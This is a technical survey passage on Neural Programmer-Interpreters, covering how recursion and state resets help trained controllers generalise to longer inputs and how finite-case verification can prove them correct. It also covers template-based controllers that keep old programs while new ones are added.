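Bubble sort has loops inside a loop. During a sweep, BUBBLE repeatedly calls BSTEP, which compares two neighbours, swaps them if necessary and moves both pointers to the right. RESET then calls LSHIFT repeatedly to bring the pointers back to the start. BUBBLESORT alternates between BUBBLE and RESET. Cai and colleagues wrote three versions of the traces, shown here for the first sweep over three numbers, without the elementary actions:

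```
Loops              Partial recursion    Full recursion
BUBBLESORT         BUBBLESORT           BUBBLESORT
  BUBBLE             BUBBLE               BUBBLE
    BSTEP              BSTEP                BSTEP
    BSTEP              BSTEP                  BSTEP

BSTEP   (returns)
  RESET              RESET                RESET
    LSHIFT             LSHIFT               LSHIFT
    LSHIFT             LSHIFT                 LSHIFT

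LSHIFT  (returns)
  BUBBLE             BUBBLESORT           BUBBLESORT
    ...                BUBBLE               BUBBLE
                         ...                  ...
```

With partial recursion, only BUBBLESORT calls itself. This clears the record of earlier sweeps, but each sweep is still a single call to BUBBLE without a reset. With full recursion, BSTEP and LSHIFT also call themselves, so each call takes only a few steps, regardless of the array's length.

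All three versions trained on traces of sorting the same 100 arrays, each with at most two numbers. The table shows how many of 30 random arrays of each length each version sorted.

| Length of array | Loops | Partial recursion | Full recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 23% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 8, 20 and 90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Partial recursion seems to help a little at length 3, but the difference is only seven arrays against two. Three random digits are already in order 22% of the time, so a program that left every array unchanged would have done about as well.

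The training arrays explain why full recursion made such a difference. They hold only two numbers, so in the looping traces BUBBLE never calls BSTEP a second time in a sweep. In the fully recursive traces, BSTEP runs twice. The first time, there is a number under the second pointer, so BSTEP compares the two numbers, moves the pointers along and calls itself. The second time, the pointer is past the end, so BSTEP returns. Apart from differences in the digits, these are the only two situations BSTEP meets, even in an array of 90 numbers.

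The network also had to compare digits correctly, an ability that recursion doesn't provide. If the training arrays were random, more than a third of the digit pairs that need swapping probably never appeared in them, so the network must have generalised to those pairs from the ones it saw.

In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues gave the controller the result of each comparison instead of the two digits. They trained on three arrays, two with seven numbers and one with six. The looping version sorted every test array of up to five numbers and 86.7% of those with seven, but only 6.7% of those with eight and none with nine or more. The recursive version sorted every test array, up to 70 numbers. The longest sweep in training made six comparisons, and an array of eight numbers needs seven. The sudden drop at eight numbers fits the team's hypothesis that the hidden state encoded the training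 length, although they did not examine the state.

### Topological sort from a single graph

A topological sort lists the vertices of a directed graph so that every arrow points from an earlier vertex to a later one. A student might use one to list courses so that each comes after its prerequisites. Cai and colleagues' program uses depth-first search, which follows arrows until it reaches a vertex with no unvisited successors, records that vertex and goes back to the previous one.

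The environment stores the graph, the result, a colour for each vertex that shows how far the search has progressed there, and a stack of vertices to return to. Besides its arguments, the controller receives only three facts: the colour of the next possible starting vertex, the colour of the active vertex's next successor, and whether the stack is empty. It doesn't receive the vertices' numbers, because larger graphs have higher numbers that don't appear when the network is trained on small graphs.

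Four of the programs contained loops, and Cai and colleagues replaced each loop with a self-call at the end of the program. The elementary actions stayed the same, in the same order, and both versions trained on the same graphs. Because only the arrangement of the calls changed, topological sort gives a particularly clean comparison of the two versions.

Trained on six traces, one from a graph of five vertices and five from graphs of seven, the recursive and looping versions both solved every test graph, up to 120 vertices. Trained on a single trace from a five-vertex graph, the recursive version still solved every test graph, up to 70 vertices. The looping version solved only two of 30 random graphs with five vertices, and none with eight or more.

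The looping version failed on graphs of the same size as its training graph, so length cannot be the whole explanation. It may have memorised the sequence of calls in its only training example instead of learning how to respond to the colours. Frequent state resets would make such memorisation harder, because they leave the network too little history to track its place in the sequence.

### Quicksort and the ranges still to sort

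Quicksort is the only one of the four tasks that needs more than tail recursion. It takes the last number in a range as the pivot, moves all larger numbers to the pivot's right and the rest to its left, then sorts each side. For example, the array 4 2 5 1 3 has 3 as its pivot and becomes 2 1 3 4 5 after the first split. QUICKSORT then calls itself on positions 1 to 2. When that call returns, the caller still has to sort positions 4 to 5.

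NPI's call stack is not enough for this. It restores the caller's hidden state, which tells the network which step comes next, but the pointers that mark the current range belong to the environment. The inner call has moved them, and RUN does not put them back. Cai and colleagues therefore gave the environment two stacks of its own, one for the low end of each pending range and one for the high end. In outline, the recursive program is:

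```
QUICKSORT:
    if the range on top of the stacks has fewer than two numbers, return
    PARTITION                      (split the range around the pivot)
    push the right-hand range, then the left-hand range
    point to the range on top      (1 to 2 in the example)
    QUICKSORT
    pop that range
    point to the range on top      (now 4 to 5)
    QUICKSORT
    pop that range
```

The looping version uses the same two stacks. It repeatedly takes a range from them, splits it and pushes the two parts back, until no ranges are left. The stacks give both versions a hand-built memory for unfinished work, so the network never has to store a range itself.

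Cai and colleagues trained both on four traces of five-number arrays and again tested them on 30 random arrays of each length:

| Length of array | Loops | Recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 and 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| 15 | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 30% | 100% |
| 25 and 30 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 70 | 0% | 100% |

The experiment doesn't show which self-calls were responsible. Besides calling QUICKSORT twice, the recursive version has a tail-recursive scan that compares each number in the range with the pivot. In the looping version, the scan is one long call without a reset, like a sweep in bubble sort. Making only the scan recursive might have been enough, but Cai and colleagues did not report that test.

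### When recursion made a difference

In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the looping versions of addition and topological sort also generalised to every size tried, given 200 and six traces respectively. Recursion was needed when there were fewer traces or when, as in bubble sort, the examples were too short to show a loop repeating. Cai and colleagues argue that recursion is essential for neural programs to generalise, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

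More data might also have helped the looping sorters, which Cai and colleagues trained only on short arrays. In Reed and de Freitas's experiment, more and longer examples extended the range of the looping bubble sort to about 60 numbers but did not remove the limit.

Tests on 30 random problems can also miss occasional failures. A program that fails on one array in twenty would still pass all 30 about a fifth of the time. But the longest tests are more convincing than a sample of 30 might seem, because bubble sort makes 8,010 comparisons on an array of 90 numbers. Sorting 30 such arrays takes about 240,000 comparisons, with correct pointer moves between them. The tables give one accuracy for each setting and don't show how it varies over repeated training runs. This matters because Li, Tarlow and colleagues had found that NPI's results depend on the random starting point.

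The experiments also do not separate the effect of recursion from that of resetting the hidden state. With tail recursion, a new call starts with the same program embedding, the same view of the environment and a hidden state of zero. A loop that reset its hidden state to zero before every repetition would give the network practically the same input. Cai and colleagues did not train such a loop, so the benefit in addition, bubble sort and topological sort may come entirely from the reset.

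### Later comparisons

*Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (Li, Gimeno and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to that missing test. It used a controller with no recurrent memory, which receives comparisons between a few numbers in the list and learns from a teacher's step-by-step traces. After training on lists of 10 to 20 numbers, the controller sorted all 100 test lists of length 1,000 without subprograms or self-calls. A network that received the whole list at every step sorted none of the lists of 40 or more numbers. As with NPI's addition, a local view and little or no state carried between steps were enough to generalise to longer inputs.

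Li, Gimeno and colleagues later added function calls to make sorting faster, which is a different benefit from reliability on long inputs. They proved that the original set of actions allows only algorithms whose running time grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length. With calls, the controller could imitate quicksort perfectly. On 1,000 numbers, quicksort needs about 28,000 steps on average, while bubble sort needs about 750,000.

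A stack can matter more when the network has to return to earlier work. Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković (2023), in *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, studied depth-first search with a graph neural network, which keeps a vector for each vertex and updates it from its neighbours' vectors. They trained on graphs of up to 32 vertices and tested on graphs of 96. An earlier design without a stack averaged 54%. They then taught the network when to push and pop, and withheld the variables that would have let it backtrack without a stack.

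| Stack | Hidden state carries over | Accuracy at 96 vertices |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73% |
| None | Yes | 79% |
| One vector for the whole graph | No | 73% |
| One vector for each vertex | No | 100% |
| One vector for each vertex | Yes | 99.8% |

These are averages over three training runs. The reset made almost no difference once the network had a separate stack for each vertex. The single graph-wide stack did no better on large graphs than having no stack. Here the benefit came from recovering detailed information about earlier steps, which tail-recursive addition never needs.

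Jürß and colleagues also object that Cai and colleagues' method cannot reason as a recursive algorithm does, because it neither saves nor restores state. This is wrong about NPI, whose call stack stores each caller's hidden state. But the objection is partly fair for quicksort and topological sort, because the ranges and vertices to return to are kept on stacks that the designers built into the environment.

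Few people have directly tried to repeat the NPI experiments. Cai and colleagues confirmed the original result on addition with their own implementation. The programmer dkamm, in *Neural Programmer Interpreter*, could not reproduce it, but one informal attempt with unpolished code is weak evidence. Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018), in *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, trained a recursive NPI on traces, but they used it to study forgetting rather than longer inputs.

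Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, again compared looping and recursive bubble sort, but trained both from reward. When a search procedure helped to choose each step, the recursive version sorted all the test lists of 100 numbers and the looping version sorted 40%. Without the search, both sorted 10%. The gap may not be due to recursion alone, because the two versions trained on lists of different lengths and the recursive one worked in an environment that showed each call only its own part of the list. The results without search do show that recursion cannot make up for a network that often chooses the wrong step.

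Researchers have since compared flat and recursive traces in language models. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) trained models on records of searches in the game of Go. On positions like those in training, it reports 91.8% accuracy with the recursive format and 73.4% with the whole search written out as one text. The reported gap is wider on longer searches. Such comparisons are hard to make fair. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), for example, one expression gives a single flat training example but many short recursive ones, so the same number of expressions gives the two formats different numbers of examples.

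*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that NPI's traces supervise calls and returns explicitly, so they also show the network where to call itself. Cai and colleagues left to future work models that develop recursion on their own, or that learn it from partial or non-recursive traces.

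## How recursion makes a proof of correctness possible

A network may get many long inputs right and still fail on the next one, and there is no general way to calculate how long the test inputs need to be. *Differentiable Exact Learning* proves this for finite-state controllers that read and write on an unlimited grid. No algorithm can take any two of these controllers and compute a length such that, if they behave identically on all inputs up to that length, they behave identically on all longer inputs too. A guarantee for every length therefore has to use something specific about the program. Cai and colleagues used the structure of recursive calls to give what they believed was the first such guarantee for a neural program.

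Their method compares the trained network with a reference program, an ordinary hand-written program for the same task. At any point during a call, the network has received a sequence of inputs since the call began, one for each step. Each input consists of an observation, the running program and its arguments. Let $V$ be the set of all such sequences that can occur while solving a valid problem. The statement to prove is

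$$\forall i \in V: \quad M(i) \Downarrow P(i)$$

where $M$ is the network and $P$ the reference program. The arrow means that running the network on the sequence $i$ produces the reference program's next step, with the same call, the same arguments and the same decision about returning. If this holds for every sequence in $V$, the network takes exactly the same steps as the reference program on every valid problem, and so reaches the same answer.

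### Why there are finitely many cases

If $V$ is finite, one can prove the statement by running the network on every sequence in it. Recursion makes this possible because the network's state resets at the start of each call and each call ends within a few steps. A program that can receive at most $m$ different inputs at each step and runs for at most $T$ steps contributes at most $m + m^2 + \dots + m^T$ sequences.

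For recursive addition, $T$ is three. In the looping version, $T$ grows with the number of columns, so the list of sequences is infinite. Checking the loop on every sum of up to 100 columns would not show what its hidden state does at column 101.

### Binary addition by hand

A simplified version of binary addition illustrates the whole argument. The two inputs have the same number of bits, and the controller receives only the two input symbols and the carry in the current column. The elementary actions are writing an answer bit, recording a carry in the next column, and moving one column to the left.

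```
ADD:
    if the column is past the end and has no carry, return
    ADD_COLUMN
    MOVE
    ADD, then return

ADD_COLUMN:
    WRITE the answer bit
    CARRY the new carry to the next column, then return
```

A column can be in only ten states:

| First number | Second number | Carry in | Answer bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
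| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| end | end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| end | end | 0 | none: return | none |

The network's next step depends on everything it has received since the call began, so the check has to cover sequences of columns as well as single columns:

| Program | Received so far in this call | Correct next step | Cases |
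|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | The empty last column | Return | 1 |
| ADD | Any other column | Call ADD_COLUMN | 9 |
| ADD | The same column twice | MOVE | 9 |
| ADD | The same column twice, then the next column | Call ADD, then return | 41 |
| ADD_COLUMN | A column | WRITE the bit in the table above | 9 |
| ADD_COLUMN | The same column twice | CARRY the value in the table above, then return | 9 |

The 41 cases come from pairs of neighbouring columns. Each of the eight columns with digits determines the carry into the next column, which then holds one of four pairs of bits or the end marker. That makes 40 pairs of columns. In the last case, the column past the end has a carry, and only the empty column can follow it.

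There are 78 cases in total, and all of them occur in sums of at most three bits. Three bits are enough because one column can produce a carry, the next can receive it, and the third can be the receiving column's neighbour. There are only 84 such sums (4 + 16 + 64), so the network can be checked by running it on all of them and comparing every step of its traces with the reference program's.

If the network passes, induction on the number of columns left to add, $n$, shows that it adds numbers of any length correctly. The induction proves that, for every $n$, ADD completes the sum correctly whenever it starts with $n$ columns left and the correct carry.

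- For $n = 0$, only the end of the numbers is left. Without a carry, ADD returns. With a carry, it writes 1, moves on and calls ADD on the empty column, which returns.
- Now assume the claim for $n$ and take a sum with $n + 1$ columns left. The current column is in one of the eight states with digits, and the network has passed the check for each of them. It therefore writes the right bit, records the right carry, moves left and calls ADD. The new call starts with a hidden state of zero, the right carry and $n$ columns left, so by assumption it completes the sum.

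Tests on short sums cannot prove that a controller is correct if it keeps its state from column to column. *Differentiable Exact Learning* constructs a 14-state controller that matches every action of a correct binary adder on all sums of up to three bits, but stops too early on longer ones. The correct adder needs 11 states, so three extra states are enough to allow a wrong rule that fits all the short sums. A program that resets its state at every column, as ADD does here, cannot follow such a rule.

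### Finding every valid sequence

For larger programs, Cai and colleagues derive $V$ from the reference program. For each subprogram, they record which observations are possible when it starts and when it ends. They begin with the main program's possible first observations and follow the reference program step by step. When it takes an elementary action, they work out how the observation can change. When it calls a subprogram, they look up the possible final observations in the record. They add any new observations to the record and repeat the process until the record stops changing.

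In the binary example, the first column has four possible states, one for each pair of bits without a carry. Following ADD once from these states adds the same four pairs with a carry and the two states past the last column. A second pass adds no new states, so the set of ten is complete.

The record of final observations matters most for quicksort, because quicksort continues after it calls itself. The inner call has moved the pointers, so the sequences in $V$ must include the observation the caller receives next.

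One can also run the reference program on many problems and collect the sequences that occur. This may miss rare sequences, so Cai and colleagues say one must still check which observations can follow each other. They reasoned through these cases by hand and suggested automating the work.

A set that is too small gives a false guarantee. If the list above left out the carry past the end, a network could pass every check and still return too early on 1 + 1, leaving the answer 0 instead of 10. A set that is too large could fail a network that adds perfectly. It might contain 1 + 1 followed by a column without a carry, which never happens in a real sum, and the reference program may not define a correct step for such a sequence.

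### The verification sets

After deriving $V$, Cai and colleagues looked for ordinary problems that would produce all of its sequences. These problems form the verification set.

| Task | What the controller receives, besides its arguments | Verification set |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The symbols in four cells | 20,181 sums |
| Topological sort | Two vertex colours and whether the stack is empty | 73 graphs |
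| Quicksort | Four yes-or-no facts | One array of ten numbers |
| Modified bubble sort | Four yes-or-no facts | One array of ten numbers |

On every problem in these sets, the recursive programs produced the same traces as the reference programs, which completed the proofs.

The addition set assumes that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. Its size matches a count of the possible cases, which total 20,181. Two neighbouring columns can hold 100 × 100 combinations of digits, each with or without a carry into the right-hand column, which makes 20,000 cases. The leftmost column adds 100 sums of two one-digit numbers and 81 pairs of non-zero digits that receive a carry.

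The network trained on 200 sums of at most three digits, which contain at most 400 pairs of neighbouring columns. The training data therefore covered at most 2% of the 20,000 cases, yet the network handled all of them correctly. The verification set tests every pair of columns directly, so the proof does not assume that the network generalises to unseen pairs.

For topological sort, each colour has four values, so there are 32 conceivable observations. Most cannot occur at any given point in the program. Cai and colleagues derived the possible sequences by hand and generated random graphs until the graphs covered every sequence.

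Bubble sort became easy to verify only after a change to the controller's input. During one call to BSTEP in the original version, the controller receives two neighbouring digits, then the same digits in the right order, then the larger one and the next digit in the array. This allows up to 1,000 combinations of three digits, not counting the cases at the ends of the array. Cai and colleagues found that exposing the digits made the verification set much harder to construct.

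In the modified version, the controller's only inputs are whether the two numbers are in order, whether each pointer is inside the array, and whether the sweep counter has reached the end. The same call then has about six cases. The first pair is either in order or not, and the next pair is in order, out of order or past the end. Sorting ten numbers takes 90 comparisons, so a single array can produce every case. The modified program can also sort anything that has an order, not just digits.

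The environment now compares the numbers, so the proof covers only what the program does with the result. Cai and colleagues did not verify the version in which the network learned to compare the digits.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof shows that the network does the same thing as the reference program. Someone must still write that program and show, by ordinary means, that it sorts or adds correctly and always finishes, so the method cannot certify a procedure that nobody yet knows how to write. The elementary actions must also work exactly as described, and the environment must have enough room for the problem.

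The method also needs a small number of distinct observations. Cai and colleagues note that with images of handwritten digits or recordings of speech, there could be too many possible cases to list, or even infinitely many. The method therefore does not cover NPI's original car task, in which the controller works from pixels.

Small design choices can determine whether a proof is practical. An earlier version of the team's quicksort program had no action for moving one pointer directly to another's position, so it needed more subprograms and observations. This made the cases too difficult to work out. The team redesigned the program, although the earlier version had generalised just as well in tests.

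### Recursion or bounded state?

The proof does not support Cai and colleagues' claim that recursion is necessary. It depends on a known starting state, a limited number of steps before the next reset, and a finite set of observations. A loop that resets its state, which their experiments did not include as a comparison, could also meet these conditions. In the binary example, replacing the last line of ADD with "set the hidden state to zero and start again from the top" would leave the 78 cases and the induction essentially the same.

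Even quicksort could work this way, because its looping version already keeps the ranges still to sort in the environment. If that version reset its state at the start of every pass, including each pass of the scan that compares numbers with the pivot, it would also have finitely many cases.

In *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a loop of this kind on 30 textbook algorithms, using larger inputs for testing than for training. Their baseline was a graph neural network that predicts the algorithm's state after each step and also carries its internal vectors forward. In ForgetNet, they removed those vectors, so each step starts only from the predicted state. Averaged over ten runs, ForgetNet did better than the baseline on 23 of the 30 tasks. Accuracy rose by 67 percentage points on depth-first search, 25 on insertion sort and 13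 on bubble sort.

It did worse on some tasks. Bohde and colleagues attribute this to training, since early predictions are poor and each step depends entirely on the one before. Their results support resetting without self-calls but provide no proof of correctness. Dropping the internal vectors limits how much history can influence a step, but the network still combines information from a growing number of vertices, so one cannot list all its possible inputs.

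Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, removed that obstacle. Their network is also a loop with no call stack, but after each step it must assign every vertex and edge of a graph one of a fixed, finite set of states. Each vertex also receives a message from exactly one neighbour, so its next state depends on a few discrete values, however large the graph is. Edge weights and other numbers stay outside these states and affect only which neighbour sends the message.

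The network was trained on graphs of at most 16 vertices. After each of five training runs, it made no errors on six graph problems, with test graphs of up to 1,600 vertices. A check of the possible state changes and the rule for choosing a neighbour then guaranteed that the network follows the intended algorithm on a graph of any size. Without the restriction to a finite set of states, the network did no better than the baselines.

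This counts strongly against the claim that recursion is necessary. The network does not even reset its state, which carries over between steps but can take only finitely many values. However, it had substantial help, because it trained on every intermediate state of the algorithm and the researchers set the number of steps, so it did not have to learn when to stop. When they trained models on breadth-first search without the intermediate states, none achieved a perfect validation score. The best models mostly used their states to number the distances from the starting vertex, and failed on vertices farther away than those in training.

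He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, state the underlying principle more generally. They define a learner's situation as everything that determines its next action, including its internal state. Suppose a correct procedure meets only finitely many situations, all of which occur on inputs up to some length. Then a learner that takes the same actions as the procedure on those inputs will do so on every input that fits in its memory. The proof is again an induction over steps, and it involves no self-calls.

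Whether this principle applies depends on what the learner observes. He and Wu distinguish observing a position or a count, which keeps taking new values as inputs grow, from observing whether two things are the same, which has only two possible values. They show that if a learner's answers can depend on a count, there is another learner that behaves identically on all the training inputs but gives a different answer on a longer one. Cai and colleagues' environments avoid such quantities. Their quicksort controller, for example, observes whether two pointers are in the same place but not where they are.

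A controller with spare states can give the right answers without satisfying the condition, because it can reach them in another way. He and Wu trained networks with an external memory only on inputs and outputs. In their procedure for binary addition, the last new situation appears at length nine, yet networks trained on sums of up to ten symbols learned a rule that matched addition on those sums but differed from it on longer ones. Training on up to 20 symbols almost removed the problem.

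A network can also keep an ordinary, continuous hidden state throughout, but a proof then needs an extra assumption. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, the controllers learned from flat traces and never reset their state. The researchers ran each trained controller on random inputs, grouped nearby hidden states, and merged the groups into a finite machine, which has 22 states for binary addition. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, generated proofs that the extracted machines are correct for every input length, and the researchers verified the proofs. The proof for binary addition combines 50 single-step checks with an induction, and the one for decimal multiplication needs 1,509 checks.

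These proofs are about the extracted machine. They apply to the neural network only if its hidden states keep following the machine's transitions on every further input. In one test the machine stopped changing after 23 sample runs, which supports this assumption but does not prove it. Cai and colleagues' method does not need the assumption, because the reset ensures that the verification set already produces every hidden state that can occur. Their proof therefore applies to the network itself.

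The proof therefore depends on finitely many situations determining the network's behaviour. Self-calls are a convenient way to ensure this in NPI, where every call already resets the hidden state, but a loop that resets the hidden state or a network with finitely many states would also work.

### Proofs about training

Cai and colleagues prove that one trained network is correct, but another training run might produce a network that fails the check. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 instead try to prove that training will produce a network that works on longer inputs.

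*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) defines a learning method as achieving length generalisation if training on sufficiently complex problems produces a model with a low error rate on problems of any greater complexity. The paper proves that state space models, a family of recurrent networks, can achieve this if they learn from carefully constructed records of tool use. A low error rate is a weaker guarantee than the exact correctness that a verification set can establish.

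*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies how long the training inputs must be. It gives a procedure for computing a length at which any two different programs, up to a chosen complexity, disagree on at least one input. The procedure works only for classes of programs that have a learner that outputs no answer until the examples identify the program. This is compatible with the impossibility result for grid controllers because that result applies to a broader class.

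In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove that, in the limit of infinite width, a large enough group of two-layer networks learns with high probability to carry out binary addition and multiplication exactly. Each training example isolates a rule for individual bits. According to *Differentiable Exact Learning*, however, the networks must be retrained whenever the memory grows, so a single trained group does not cover inputs of every length.

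*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same theory to computations in which each vertex of a graph exchanges messages with its neighbours. Its proofs also break each algorithm into instructions on individual bits. Because checking these instructions by hand is slow, the researchers ran each algorithm's theoretical predictor and confirmed that it executed the algorithm exactly.

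## Using one fixed interpreter for a growing set of programs

If training on a new task changes the controller's weights, Cai and colleagues' proof no longer applies, and someone has to verify the old programs again. NPI could avoid this if a controller with fixed weights could run programs added later as new embeddings.

### One controller for 21 subprograms

Reed and de Freitas trained a single model on addition, sorting and the car task, and compared it with models trained on one task each. They trained and tested on problems of the same size (10-digit sums, arrays of five numbers and camera paths of up to four steps), so the comparison tests the effect of sharing a controller but not generalisation to longer inputs.

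| Task | One model per task | Shared model | Shared model after adding MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car task, familiar cars | 89.5% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Car task, new cars | 88.7% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Finding the maximum | – | – | 100% |

The shared model learned all 21 subprograms, but its score on addition dropped by three percentage points. Reed and de Freitas then added MAX, which finds the largest number in an array. MAX calls BUBBLESORT and then RJMP, a second new program that moves the pointers to the right-hand end of the array, where sorting has put the largest number. They froze every weight except the embeddings of these two programs, and the scores on the old tasks did not change.

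Even with the controller frozen, adding a program can break old ones, because an old program could call the new one by mistake. Reed and de Freitas describe two safeguards. The trainer can include traces of the old programs while fitting the new embeddings, or the interpreter can block each program from calling any program added after it, which requires no old training data.

However, MAX was easy to add because it makes two calls in a fixed order, and RJMP only repeats an existing subprogram until the pointers reach the end, much as RESET does in the other direction. The experiment shows that a fixed controller can run new programs built from familiar patterns, but it provides little evidence about programs with an unfamiliar structure.

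### Two obstacles to a larger library

Xiao and colleagues identified two reasons why NPI might not work well with a large library of programs. At every step the controller chooses among all the programs in memory, which becomes harder as their number grows into the hundreds or thousands. It also learns programs separately even when they share a pattern. For example, the recursive forms of ADD and BSTEP both check for the end, process the current position, move on and call themselves, but what the controller learns about one need not carry over to the other.

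One goal is a universal controller, which can run every program in a clearly defined, infinite set with fixed weights. The only known way to tell whether a trained NPI controller can run a given program is to try to fit an embedding for it.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, constructed a single transformer that can in theory compute any computable function if its prompt contains the right instructions. The result assumes exact arithmetic and as many intermediate steps as the computation needs. They worked out the weights by hand, so their theorem doesn't show that training would find such a network.

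### Templates and the programs that fill them in

Xiao and colleagues' solution, the Combinatory NPI, limits the controller to four program templates, which they call combinators. Each template has slots for up to three programs, here called a1, a2 and a3, and all but the first also test a condition:

```
SEQUENCE(a1, a2, a3):
    a1, a2, a3

CONDITION(test; a1, a2, a3):
    if the test holds:  a1, a2
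    otherwise:          a3

LINEAR_RECURSION(test; a1, a2, a3):
    if the test holds:  a1, a2, this template again
    otherwise:          a3

TREE_RECURSION(test; a1, a2, a3):
    if the test holds:
        a1
        a2              (puts the subproblems on a stack)
        this template again, for each subproblem
        a3
```

Every other program is either an elementary action or an applier, a one-line program that names a template and fills in its slots. An applier's embedding is simply a row of keys:

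$$p_{applier} = [\,k_{template},\; k_{test},\; k_{a1},\; k_{a2},\; k_{a3}\,]$$

The system runs an applier as follows:

1. A fixed routine splits the embedding into its five keys and finds the stored item that matches each one. The LSTM takes no part in this.
2. The routine fills in a table, called a frame, that binds each slot to an actual program. An extra slot, self, points to the template and allows it to call itself.
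3. The controller starts the template, with its hidden state set to the template's embedding. Its only input at each step is one bit from a detector, a separate yes-or-no classifier for the condition being tested.
4. The controller gives each slot a score, and the system runs whichever program the frame lists for the highest-scoring slot.

In symbols, if $c_t$ is the detector's bit, $S_j$ the score of slot $j$ and $F$ the frame, then

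$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(c_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad z = \arg\max_j S_j(h_t), \qquad \text{next program} = F[z]$$

If the chosen slot holds another applier, the procedure begins again with a new frame. If the choice is self, the template restarts with the same frame and detector. The controller chooses among at most nine options, however many programs the library contains.

### One pass of bubble sort

In this notation, one sweep of bubble sort uses three appliers. NOP is an action that does nothing, and P1 and P2 are the two pointers used for comparison.

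```
COMPSWAP = CONDITION(is the number at P1 larger?; SWAP, NOP, NOP)
RSHIFT   = SEQUENCE(P1_RIGHT, P2_RIGHT, NOP)
BSTEP    = LINEAR_RECURSION(is P2 inside the array?; COMPSWAP, RSHIFT, NOP)
```

In this example, the array is 5 2 8, with P1 on the 5 and P2 on the 2. The frame for BSTEP binds a1 to COMPSWAP, a2 to RSHIFT, a3 to NOP and self to LINEAR_RECURSION. The table shows each choice the controller makes while running this template.

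| Run of the template | P2 inside the array? | Slot chosen | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | a1 | COMPSWAP swaps 5 and 2, giving 2 5 8 |
| First | Yes | a2 | RSHIFT moves the pointers to 5 and 8 |
| First | Yes | self | The template runs again |
| Second | Yes | a1 | COMPSWAP leaves 5 and 8 in place |
| Second | Yes | a2 | RSHIFT moves P2 past the end |
| Second | No | self | The template runs again |
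| Third | No | a3 | NOP, then return |

The detector's output can change during a run, as it does on the sixth line, so the controller must store the fact that the test held when the run began and that it has already used a1 and a2. It needs no other memory, and it receives neither the numbers nor the names of the programs.

The addition procedure fits the same template, with ADD_COLUMN in slot a1, MOVE_LEFT in slot a2 and a detector for columns that still need adding. The controller therefore runs the same program to add a row of digits as it does to sweep through an array. The full sort also uses the template, with BSTEP in a1, a pointer-resetting program in a2 and a test of the pointer that counts sweeps.

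### Keeping old programs while learning new ones

The controller has little to learn. Xiao and colleagues trained it on 11 abstract traces for the four templates. Each trace lists the detector's answers and the correct slots. To test the controller's capacity, they also wrote out all 57 templates that have three program slots, branch only at the start and call themselves only at the end. An LSTM with five cells, compared with the hundreds in NPI's controller, learned them all.

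Another version replaced the learned template embeddings with a second LSTM that read a template's text and set the controller's starting state. This version also ran all 57 templates perfectly with seven cells.

The main experiment tested whether learning new programs made a system forget old ones. Xiao and colleagues trained each system on one set of programs until it made no errors, froze the controller, trained the system on a second set, and then tested it on the first set again. For the Combinatory NPI, the two sets were random halves of the 57 templates. For a recursive NPI, each set called its own group of four base programs, as if the two groups belonged to different tasks.

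| System | Programs in each set | Accuracy on new programs | Accuracy on old programs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive NPI | Half of those possible | Above 90% | 12.9% |
| Recursive NPI | Half of those possible | Above 97% | 3.3% |
| Recursive NPI | All of those possible | Above 90% | 6.5% |
| Recursive NPI | All of those possible | Above 97% | 1.7% |
| Combinatory NPI | Half of the templates | 97.7% | 100% |

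Recursive NPI forgot the most when the two sets were complete, which meant that more of the new programs shared a pattern with an old one. This fits Xiao and colleagues' objection to learning such programs separately.

A difference in training may explain why this result seems to contradict the success of MAX. Xiao and colleagues found that recursive NPI could not learn the new programs unless they also retrained the keys that identify programs in memory. Changing these keys can redirect an old program's calls even when the controller is frozen. Xiao and colleagues don't report using either of Reed and de Freitas's safeguards, which might have reduced the damage to old programs.

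The Combinatory NPI did not learn the new templates perfectly either, scoring 97.7%. This matters little if the original four templates are enough, because new tasks then require only new appliers and detectors. But if a task needed a fifth template, the frozen controller might not run that template reliably.

Separating control from perception also shortens verification. For bubble sort, Xiao and colleagues count 2,078 test inputs to verify the six subprograms of recursive NPI, but only 123 to verify the four detectors of the Combinatory NPI. The Combinatory NPI's controller needs checking only once for all tasks. Cai and colleagues had already achieved a similar reduction with their modified bubble sort.

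### What the universality theorem requires

Xiao and colleagues prove that the Combinatory NPI can run any program built from its templates, on inputs of any size, and continue to run the old programs correctly as the library grows. The theorem has two conditions:

- The controller and its template embeddings, including a built-in helper for tree recursion, must pass verification before their weights are frozen.
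- The detectors for each new task must also be trained and verified.

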